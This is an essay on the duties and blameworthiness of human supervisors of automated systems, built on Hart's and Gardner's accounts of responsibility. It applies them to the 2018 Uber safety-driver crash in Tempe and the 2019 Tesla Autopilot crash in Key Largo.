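# What human supervisors of automated systems are responsible for: their duties and the harms that follow

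## What a supervisor of a machine can be responsible for

A supervisor of an automated system monitors a machine while it works and steps in when it fails or meets something it cannot handle. Airline pilots do this with autopilots, and operators do it in the control rooms of factories and power stations. Since the mid-2010s, ordinary motorists have also done it in cars that steer and brake automatically. Some officials and clinicians do a similar job, checking an AI system's recommendations before anyone acts on them.

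Suppose an attendant rides on a driverless shuttle bus that carries visitors around a hospital site at 15 kilometres an hour. Her employer has told her to watch the path ahead and press a stop button if the shuttle fails to slow for someone in its way. For weeks she never needs to press it. Then, while she is reading messages on her phone, the shuttle's sensors miss a man on a crossing, and the shuttle hits him and breaks his leg.

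If a supervisor stops watching a machine and someone is injured, most people would call her responsible. They could mean that watching was her job, that her lapse helped cause the injury, that she deserves blame for it, or that she should pay compensation. The first can be true even if the others are all false. This is more likely when a machine does most of the work, because the supervisor may then have a formal duty but little power over what happens.

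### Hart's sea captain

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1907–1992) used a story about a sea captain to distinguish four main senses of "responsibility". The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. Hart called this role responsibility, meaning the specific duties that come with a distinctive place in a social organisation, including that of a parent or host as well as an official. On his last voyage the captain drank every night, and the ship went down. Someone who says that he was responsible for the loss may mean only that he caused it, which is causal responsibility. The captain held the winter storms responsible instead, which is also correct usage, since weather and icy roads can be causally responsible for things just as people can. Some thought him mad, but doctors judged him responsible for his actions,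 meaning that he had the normal powers of understanding, reasoning and self-control. Hart called this capacity responsibility. The courts then convicted the captain of negligence and held him liable for the lost lives and property. Liability responsibility covers being open to punishment or bound to pay compensation, as well as the moral counterparts, deserving blame and owing amends.

The shuttle attendant has role responsibility and capacity responsibility. Whether she has causal responsibility depends on what would have happened had she looked up, not on her job description. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) makes this point more generally, noting that assigning duties to a person does not determine how much that person's actions influence the outcome. The shuttle itself can also be a cause of the injury. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*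 (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's scheme to AI and argues that a machine can have causal responsibility and tasks, but no moral or legal duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system treats it as a person. The paper also cautions that role responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for liability, so finding the person who had the duty does not establish that she is liable.

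The political philosopher Robert Goodin and the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shorten Hart's list to task responsibility and blame responsibility. Hansson prefers "task" to "role" because "role" suits a job with a contract but is an odd word for a neighbour who has promised to water the plants, though she too has taken on a task. He prefers "blame" to "liability" because liability is a matter for the courts, whereas moral argument is usually about whether someone deserves blame. He doesn't count Hart's other two senses, capacity and cause, as kinds of responsibility. Capacity is what a person needs in order to be responsible, and an icy road that leads to a crash is simply a cause. He also avoids the common labels "forward-looking" and "backward-looking", because duties can lie in the past and blame in the future. A historian can study the duties physicians had in a medieval epidemic,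 and a planner can consider the blame a decision will bring.

According to Goodin (1995), in *Responsibilities*, duties require particular actions, while task responsibilities require results. Hart's term "role responsibility" is neutral between the two, so it better suits a job like the attendant's, where it is an open question whether she owes her employer an action or a result.

Outcome responsibility means being answerable for a harm that has happened. It is broader than blame, since a person can answer for a harm by taking punishment, paying or making amends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Responsibility* describes a customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase. Many people think the customer owes the owner something, though few think the customer deserves blame. This is no-fault outcome responsibility, which the legal historian and philosopher Tony Honoré made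 central to a theory of liability.

### Duty and harm can come apart

A supervisor can keep or breach the duty, and either way someone may or may not get hurt. This gives four combinations in the shuttle example.

| | No one hurt | Someone hurt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Duty kept** | An ordinary trip. | She watches and presses the button in time, the brakes fail, and the shuttle hits the man. She has done nothing wrong, though she may still feel that she owes him something. |
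| **Duty breached** | She reads her phone and the crossing is empty. She deserves blame for the lapse, and her employer may dismiss her, but there is no harm to answer for. | She reads her phone and the shuttle breaks the man's leg. She deserves blame for the lapse. Blame for the leg needs further argument. |

Zipursky notes in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck* that tort law (the law of civil wrongs) makes a negligent driver liable for injuring someone, but not if the negligence happens to injure nobody. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. Traffic offences fill part of this gap in liability, since the police can fine a driver for using a phone on an empty road.

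A supervisor can breach her duty, and a man can be hurt, without her lapse having had anything to do with his injury. Anyone who finds both still has to check whether the breach contributed to the injury.

### When a breach grounds blame for the harm

Porter and colleagues say a role responsibility is appropriate when it is clearly stated, fits the context, is achievable with the support available, and does not conflict with the person's other tasks. They also list the elements of negligence in common-law countries: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm caused by the breach, and harm within the scope of the duty. Combining the two lists gives five conditions for blaming a supervisor for an outcome.

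1. Someone validly assigned the duty to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor could keep it.
3. The supervisor breached it.
4. Keeping it would have prevented the harm (the difference test).
5. The harm was of the kind the duty guards against.

The shuttle company wrote the duty to watch into the attendant's job description, explained it in training and gave her nothing else to do while the shuttle moves, so the condition of assignment is met. That would be less clear if the company also expected her to check passes and give directions between stops. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) adapts a list of ways assignments go wrong from earlier safety engineering: nobody has the duty, two people have it, or nobody has told the person who has it. A company might believe that staff in a remote control room are watching the crossing while those staff believe the attendant is.

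She breached her duty by looking at her phone. She could have kept that duty if the windscreen was clean, the button worked and lay under her hand, and she was twenty minutes into her shift. If she had been in her fourth hour of watching an empty path, whether she could have kept it would depend on how long people can sustain attention, which is a matter for experiments. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not appropriate to hold people fully responsible when the responsibilities they faced were unrealistic.

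The difference test here depends on the shuttle's stopping distance. At 15 km/h the shuttle covers about 4.2 metres a second. If the attendant takes 1.5 seconds to notice the man and press the button, the shuttle travels a little over 6 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels about another 4.3 metres, so it needs about 11 metres in total to stop. If the man was in plain view on the crossing from 40 metres away, an attentive attendant would have had more than nine seconds and would have stopped the shuttle well short of him, so the attendant's breach made the difference.

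If the man instead steps out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead, the shuttle hits him before even the most watchful attendant could have touched the button. She has still breached her duty, and her employer may still dismiss her for it, but she doesn't deserve blame for the broken leg because it would have happened anyway. In real accidents, the distances are seldom this clear. Whether the supervisor is to blame for the harm then depends on estimates of when the hazard became visible and how fast a person would have reacted, and investigators can disagree about both.

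The last condition is easy to overlook because preventing collisions is exactly the attendant's job, but it matters in unusual cases. Suppose the shuttle runs perfectly while she reads her phone, and a thief takes a handbag from the front seat, which he would not have dared to do had she been looking up. She fails the difference test. But the company asked her to watch the path to protect people in the shuttle's way, not to prevent theft, so she deserves blame for the lapse but not for the stolen handbag.

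### A duty to watch and a duty to prevent

So far her duty has been to watch and press a button. A company could try to give her a stronger duty, such as ensuring that the shuttle hits nobody. In *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, a chapter in *Relating to Responsibility*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2001) distinguishes obligations to try from obligations to succeed. Whether someone meets an obligation to succeed depends only on whether they achieve the goal. A drunk driver who weaves home without hitting anyone has met an obligation not to injure people, while a driver who takes every conceivable precaution and still injures someone has failed to meet it. Whether someone meets an obligation to try depends only on the steps they take towards the goal.

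Strict liability, meaning liability that does not depend on fault, enforces an obligation to succeed. Gardner argues that how careful someone was is irrelevant under strict liability, so people who take it for a demand for extreme care have it backwards. An obligation to succeed also does not imply an obligation to be as careful as possible, because extra care eventually stops lowering the chance of harm and then starts to raise it. Gardner contrasts walking a tightrope, which calls for a great deal of care, with walking over hot coals, where picking one's steps only prolongs the burning. Similarly, a shuttle attendant who hit the stop button for every pigeon would throw standing passengers to the floor.

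Negligence law imposes a duty between these two. A person commits the tort of negligence only if they take too little care and injure someone, so Gardner describes the duty as one not to fail for want of trying. A person can satisfy it by being careful enough or by being lucky. If the shuttle attendant has a strict duty to prevent collisions, she does wrong whenever someone gets hurt. If she has only a duty to watch, she does wrong whenever she reads her phone. Under negligence law, she does wrong only if she reads her phone and someone gets hurt as a result.

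Gardner also describes a disagreement about what is morally basic in negligence. On one reading, the wrong is the carelessness, and the law requires an injury for practical reasons, such as limiting the number of lawsuits. On the rival reading, the wrong is injuring someone, and the law requires carelessness out of fairness, so that people can know in advance how to avoid liability. On the first reading, but not the second, the attendant who looks at her phone before an empty crossing has done essentially the same wrong as the one whose shuttle breaks someone's leg.

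Another of Gardner's arguments counts against the condition that the supervisor could keep the duty. He sees no general reason to think that an obligation lapses when a person cannot perform it. The legal standard of care is impersonal, and some people will fall short of it however hard they try. This seems right as a description of negligence law, but it does less to show that such people deserve blame. The condition therefore looks easier to defend as a limit on moral blame than on liability.

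Treating attention as a matter of trying also raises a problem, because people choose to read their phones but don't choose to let their minds wander. How can a person be at fault for something that happened without their noticing? Murray and Vargas argue in *Vigilance and Control* that many unwitting omissions are failures of appropriate vigilance, and that the norms governing vigilance, together with the value of the self-control it involves, explain why people can be culpable for them. On this view, the attendant who daydreams can be at fault too. Whether she is depends on how much vigilance is appropriate for a task that gives her nothing to do for weeks, which is open to argument.

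A supervisor's duty depends largely on how it is worded. "Watch the path ahead and press stop if the shuttle does not slow" requires the attendant only to watch and press a button. She can do both and the shuttle may still hit someone. "Ensure that the shuttle does not strike pedestrians" makes her responsible for the result, so every failure of the sensors or the brakes counts as hers. "The attendant is responsible for safety" could mean either, and after an accident the parties will interpret it in opposite ways.

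People commonly promise results. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, holds that a ship's captain is responsible for getting the ship to port, not just for trying, and that "I'll do the best I can" is at most half a promise, because other people need something they can count on. His main example is a building contractor who agrees to finish a college dormitory by August 15. If strikes, accidents and bad weather delay the work, the contractor may owe the college a penalty even though he made no mistakes. Adams argues that this arrangement is fair because the contractor chose his suppliers, drew up the schedule and stood to make a profit. A duty to succeed is much harder to defend for the shuttle attendant, who chose neither the sensors nor the route and has only one button.

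### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Suppose all five conditions hold and the attendant deserves blame for the broken leg. Suppose also that an engineer at the shuttle's manufacturer knew that the sensors missed people in dark clothing and said nothing. Hansson argues that blaming the engineer more doesn't mean blaming the attendant less. If two people shoot a harmless victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, neither bears only half the blame of a lone killer. Likewise, if two speeding motorists collide at a crossroads, and the crash would have happened had only one of them been speeding, neither one's speeding excuses the other.

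The same holds for tasks. A government that makes roads safer takes on more responsibility for accidents without relieving drivers of any of theirs. Sometimes there is a trade-off, as when two brothers take alternate weeks looking after their mother and each has half the work. Hansson claims only that this is not always the case. We can still compare people's responsibility. Goodin (1995) points out in *Apportioning responsibilities* that people who act together usually share responsibility unequally, and we can say that the engineer bears more of it than the attendant without assuming that the shares add up to some total.

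Compensation does have a fixed total. If the man's treatment and lost wages come to 20,000 euros, every euro the manufacturer pays is one that the attendant and her employer don't have to pay. I suspect this is why people think of responsibility as a fixed sum.

The crossroads case also shows a weakness in the difference test. The crash would still have happened if only one motorist had slowed down, so under the test neither caused it. Porter and colleagues use a broader test, on which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions (NESS). Each motorist's speed, together with the other car's arrival at the junction, was enough for a crash, and the remaining conditions would not have been enough without that speed. Both motorists therefore count as causes. The difference test works for most supervisors, because the usual question is whether anyone in their position could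 have prevented the harm. The broader test is for cases where several failures would each have been enough to cause it.

### The human role at each level of driving automation

The usual vocabulary for a supervisor's role in road traffic comes from J3016, a standard that SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) first published in 2014. It sorts driving automation into six levels by how the system and the human divide the driving.

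| Level | Name | What the system does | What the human must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving and supervise the system |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road continuously and step in at once when necessary |
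| 3 | Conditional automation | Does all the driving under certain conditions | Stay ready to drive, and take over when the car asks or has an evident fault |
| 4 | High automation | Does all the driving under certain conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if it must | Nothing while the system is driving |
| 5 | Full automation | Does all the driving wherever a human could drive | Nothing while the system is driving |

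A Level 2 driver is a supervisor in the full sense, with much the same job as the shuttle attendant, and must notice the system's mistakes without prompting from the car. A Level 3 driver may stop watching and only has to answer a takeover request, the signal that the human must resume control. Whether a person can do this depends on how much warning the car gives. Porter and colleagues use instantaneous takeover as their example of a role responsibility that nobody could realistically fulfil.

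The levels are technical descriptions with no legal force, and they classify a system by what its developer intends it to do. A prototype intended as a Level 4 car therefore counts as Level 4 even while the developer tests it on public roads with an employee behind the wheel. That employee, the safety driver, has to watch the road as closely as any Level 2 driver, and that duty comes from the employer and traffic law.

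## The safety driver in the Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver of a prototype self-driving Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, its self-driving division, was testing in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when, at 9:58 p.m., it struck Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. Herzberg died at the scene. David Shepardson of Reuters described her death as the first recorded one involving a self-driving vehicle.

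The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB aims to prevent future accidents, so it names a "probable cause" without assigning fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Its findings are good evidence of who contributed to the crash and how, but they don't settle who deserves blame.

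### What the car detected

Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). Uber's software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and the usual behaviour of its class (vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other"). Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions and usually treated the object as stationary, and it did not brake for stationary objects beside the car's lane. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the positions that showed she was moving.

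| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Classes Herzberg as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | "Other", standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other"; predicts that she is standing still or travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
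| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer around her; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel to the left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

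The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. NTSB investigators attributed this to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, though they acknowledged that identifying objects is difficult for any such system. Uber knew that people crossed this way. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare safety drivers for jaywalkers. Because the software could not anticipate jaywalkers, avoiding them fell largely to the drivers.

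### Two sets of brakes

Uber's system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid violent braking at false alarms, Uber had programmed the system to wait one second whenever preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g). During that second the software checked the hazard and the driver had to take over, but no sound prompted her to do so. The software would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the impact less severe, the software would instead sound an alert and slow the car gently.

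The Volvo also came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could both detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The factory braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain supported it. Before the crash, Uber had relied on the driver instead of the factory system. Afterward, it resolved the conflict by changing its radar frequencies and agreeing with Volvo which command should take priority, and it left the factory system on.

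### The job and how Uber supervised it

Uber told its safety drivers to watch the road and the system, hold their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, take over in an emergency, and log unusual events on a dashboard tablet. It banned phones. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven this route 73 times with the system on.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. A tablet made logging easier, but the NTSB concluded that the move to one person removed a safeguard and gave the remaining driver more to do, including a reason to look away from the road. A colleague in the passenger seat could also have seen what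 Vasquez was looking at.

A camera inside the car recorded the safety driver. NTSB investigators found that while the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television show for the whole trip.

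Uber's managers could have watched such recordings after any shift, but rarely did, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even in those few checks, they caught 18 drivers using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez, who had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

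Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its log shows no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She wasn't watching the road in either version. The lawyers' version would matter more for Uber, because a company that expects drivers to keep up with work messages at the wheel helps to distract them.

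### Whose duties, and who breached them

In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) asked who held the role relevant to each NTSB finding, what duties came with that role and whether the law imposed them. The table below follows the same approach and adds some duties from the accident report.

| Party | Duty | Source of the duty | Breached? |
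| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vasquez | Watch the road and take over in an emergency | Uber's procedures and training; Arizona's rule that drivers take due care to avoid pedestrians | Yes |
| Vasquez | Keep off phones and video while driving | Uber's policy; Arizona traffic law on screens | Yes |
| Uber | Assess the risks of testing and guard against known weaknesses | Good practice in safety engineering | Yes |
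| Uber | Check that its drivers were watching | Its own policy of random spot-checks | Largely |
| Arizona | Vet tests before they begin | None at the time; the NTSB recommended one | No duty to breach |
| Federal road safety regulator | Evaluate developers' safety plans | None at the time; developers could submit plans voluntarily | No duty to breach |
| Herzberg | Use a crosswalk or give way to vehicles | Arizona traffic law | Yes |

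Vasquez's duties were specific and written down, mostly by Uber, but nobody had set out Uber's own duties in the same way. For each of the company's failings, Ryan Conmy and colleagues listed the specific legal duties as "none known" or "none", though they add that they are not legal experts. Arizona required only that someone be able to direct a test car's movement if necessary, and developers did not have to apply to test there, whereas California required a permit. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight.

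It is much easier to show that someone broke a written rule than that a company fell short of good practice, and I suspect this explains much of what happened in the courts.

### Would an attentive driver have stopped in time?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was still coming out of a bend beneath an overpass. Drivers in a bend don't usually scan beyond their own lanes, so investigators did not assume that a driver would have seen her that early. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of collision. By then Herzberg was entering the lane next to the car's, where a driver looking ahead would normally have seen her.

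According to the investigators, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight could have stopped before the impact point. They appear to have subtracted the car's stopping time of 2.1 seconds from the time to impact. This method gives a cautious figure, because a car covers less ground each second as it brakes. At 44 mph, with the 0.92 g of braking that police measured on that road, the car needs about 21 metres to stop. That leaves 53 metres, or about 2.7 seconds at full speed, to notice Herzberg and hit the brake. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to do so would have stopped with more than 20 metres to spare.

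It was dark, and dashcam footage shows Herzberg only in the last two seconds before the crash. But investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility much better than the footage suggests. A police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. That distance is a maximum, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for someone.

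A more serious difficulty is that a supervisor can see a pedestrian and still wait for the car to react. Uber expected its drivers to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. McDermid and Porter's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?* describes tests by Volvo in which only a third of drivers braked promptly for an emergency, although the researchers had told them that the car would not. Even if Vasquez had been attentive, she might therefore have spent part of her 2.7 seconds waiting. The NTSB's "likely" seems about right, and on that basis she meets the difference test.

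So does Uber. If Uber had left Volvo's automatic braking on, the car would probably have missed Herzberg or hit her at low speed. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Unlike the two speeding motorists at the crossroads, neither Vasquez nor Uber can argue that the other's failure would have caused the crash anyway, because either one could probably have prevented it alone.

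McDermid and Porter, writing before prosecutors charged Vasquez, doubted that she could have fulfilled her duty. They cited expert opinion that people can concentrate on monitoring for 10 to 30 minutes at most, and argued that nobody can be obliged to do what they cannot do. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that seldom fails. Both points count against Uber, which had put one person alone in the car and seldom checked on her. They are weaker as an excuse for Vasquez, because the streaming began before the car reached a public road, so her attention had not simply run out, and she didn't need vigilance to leave her phone in a bag.

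### Endangerment instead of homicide

Prosecutors announced in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In the legal section of McDermid and Porter's post, Phillip Morgan of the University of York wrote that the prosecutors had not published their reasons, and that a case against Uber probably had no chance of success. Convicting a company of causing a death is notoriously difficult, and in Britain it requires fault by senior management.

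Uber settled the civil claim by Herzberg's family on private terms. Ryan and colleagues note that Uber preferred to call the claim "resolved" because it did not admit liability. Morgan had pointed out that the family could rely on Vasquez's negligence alone, because vicarious liability makes an employer pay for its employee's negligence. They would not have needed to prove anything about Uber's software or staffing. Blaming the driver can therefore protect a company from prosecution, but the company may still have to pay compensation.

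Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation from that date. The offence was "undesignated", meaning the court could later record it as a felony or a misdemeanour. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone. NHPR reported that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

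The two offences differ in the result and the state of mind they require. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-1102. Negligent homicide; classification*, a person commits negligent homicide by causing a death with criminal negligence. Endangerment, according to the text in Justia's *13-1201. Endangerment; classification* (2023), means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. No one has to be hurt. If Herzberg had escaped unhurt, Vasquez could still have been charged with endangerment, but not with negligent homicide.

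Endangerment requires recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and disregarding it. The homicide charge required only criminal negligence, a less grave state of mind that means failing to recognise such a risk, as the law firm Shouse Law explains. Vasquez therefore admitted to a worse attitude towards her duty than the homicide charge alleged, but admitted nothing about having caused the death. In the shuttle example, she pleaded guilty to what the attendant does wrong whenever the man is on the crossing, whether or not he breaks his leg.

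The plea was a bargain, not a finding that she did not cause the death. It spared the prosecution from having to prove causation at a trial where her lawyers could have gone through each of Uber's decisions. The death still affected the sentence, because the court ordered her to pay restitution for all economic loss to all victims and left the amount open for a year.

### Mapping the failures

Ryan Conmy and colleagues drew a "bow-tie" diagram of the barriers meant to prevent a fatal collision with a pedestrian in the road. Uber was responsible for maintaining most of them, yet only the driver faced legal action. Conmy and colleagues caution that the number of barriers each party was responsible for doesn't measure how much that party contributed to the collision.

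The method in *What's my role?* also shows how one party's failure affects another's task. Every statement has the form "actor is responsible for occurrence". The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI-based system. The occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, marked with an asterisk if a machine performs it. An arrow connects the two, and its label gives the kind of responsibility, such as task, causal, legal or moral. For Tempe, Uber's software has task responsibility for warning of a collision*, and the safety driver has task responsibility for intervening, for which she uses the warning.

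Analysts then test each occurrence against guidewords that describe how it can go wrong. In their diagram of the crash, Ryan and colleagues mark the software's warning as "late", and both the driver's monitoring and Uber's risk analysis as "insufficient". Other guidewords on their list also fit. The driver's role looks "overloaded" because Uber had merged two jobs into one, and emergency braking looks "misassigned" because Uber left it to a person who got no alert until a fifth of a second before impact. On this reading, the late warning was a technical fault that also moved a risk from Uber's engineers to Vasquez.

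The labels on the arrows change after the crash. The software keeps a causal link but no moral one. Vasquez is morally accountable for insufficient monitoring and legally liable for endangerment. Uber is morally responsible for its weak safety culture, but only causally responsible for its insufficient risk analysis, on the ground that staff may have acted under pressure and felt unable to raise safety concerns. This last judgement is hard to accept because the actor in the diagram is Uber. Pressure might excuse an individual engineer, but an organisation can't excuse itself by citing pressure from its own managers. The notation is more useful for finding failures than for deciding how much blame each one deserves. Ryan and colleagues concede that such judgements may be highly subjective.

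### A moral crumple zone?

Many people see in this case a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

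One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had been commanded to close, not whether it had closed, so the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew pulled the aircraft into a stall. Elish argues that blaming the operators and pilots hides how the control room's design, and years of flying mostly on autopilot, had made their mistakes likely.

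The operators and pilots in these two cases also made serious errors, so Vasquez's breach alone doesn't rule out a moral crumple zone. But they went wrong while trying to do their jobs with confusing information. Vasquez had a clear view of the road, working brakes and probably enough time, but she was looking at a phone. She controlled where she looked, though not the software, the staffing or the disabled automatic braking. Blaming her for that lapse is therefore justified, and endangerment describes it fairly well.

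Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits better when applied to everyone else's failures. Vasquez was the only person or organisation to face a criminal charge, and no trial examined why Uber had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, removed the second operator and failed to review the recordings. The prosecutor's remark that she had one job was also not quite accurate, since Uber had given her the work of two people. Uber did, however, pay a settlement, lose its permission to test in Arizona and receive much of the NTSB's criticism. If Vasquez had been watching the road and had braked half a second too late, a conviction would have made her a clear example of a moral crumple zone.

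## The Tesla owner in the Key Largo crash of 2019

George McGee supervised an automated system as a customer, with no employer to train or watch him. Early in 2019 he bought a Tesla Model S, thinking its automated features would help on his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo in Florida. On the night of 25 April he was a few miles from home with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, combines a cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The car ran a stop sign at 62 mph (100 km/h) where the road ended at a T-junction, and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were out looking at the stars. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

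Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. Beth Bloom, a federal judge in southern Florida, decided which of their claims could go to trial. Her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts that both sides accepted.

### The dropped phone

Card Sound Road has two lanes with no divider, several curves and almost no lighting. People often walk along it or park beside it. On a road like this, Tesla's cruise control would not exceed 45 mph (72 km/h) on its own. McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster, which suspended that limit but left Autosteer working. About 66 seconds before the crash, a message on the dashboard warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Then he dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it.

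The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, and no reason was recorded. McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking."

He later acknowledged that anyone watching the road could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away. At 62 mph, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped in about 96 metres. McGee therefore meets the difference test much more easily than Vasquez. Even the plaintiffs agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

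### A job set by a touchscreen

McGee got his instructions from the car. Before using Autosteer for the first time, he had to enable it on the touchscreen. Each time he used it after that, the car displayed a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The owner's manual, also on the touchscreen, restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads (roads that traffic joins and leaves by ramps) "with a fully attentive driver".

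According to the manual, Autopilot was not meant for roads like Card Sound Road, but the car let McGee turn it on there. Tesla's customers therefore had to decide which roads were suitable as well as watch the road. Tesla defended leaving that choice to them in a 2023 statement, quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025), saying that customers were far safer when they could decide for themselves when to engage Autopilot. But while drivers already know that they must watch the road, they are unlikely to know where Autosteer is suitable unless they have read the manual. McGee had never read it, according to the motion that Tesla (2025) filed after the trial.

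Tesla's publicity gave a different impression of the driver's job. One commercial said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In a 2017 talk, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. There is no evidence that McGee saw or heard either, but he said he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of drivers with their hands off the wheel.

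The name "Autopilot" is also in dispute. The plaintiffs' lawyers noted that other carmakers use terms such as "driver assist", according to Condon's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). In a California case about a fatal crash in 2023, another federal judge found the name misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead. Tesla settled that case before trial, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). But a federal appeals court recently dismantled a class action by customers over Tesla's claims about self-driving, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

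McGee's testimony suggests that he understood his duty. He said he knew that it was his job to notice stop signs and that the car would not stop for them. But he also said he expected it to brake for a parked car. "I trusted the technology too much," he told the jury. He was wrong about what would happen if he failed in his duty. A driver who makes that mistake can accept full responsibility for watching the road and still think it fairly safe to look away for a few seconds.

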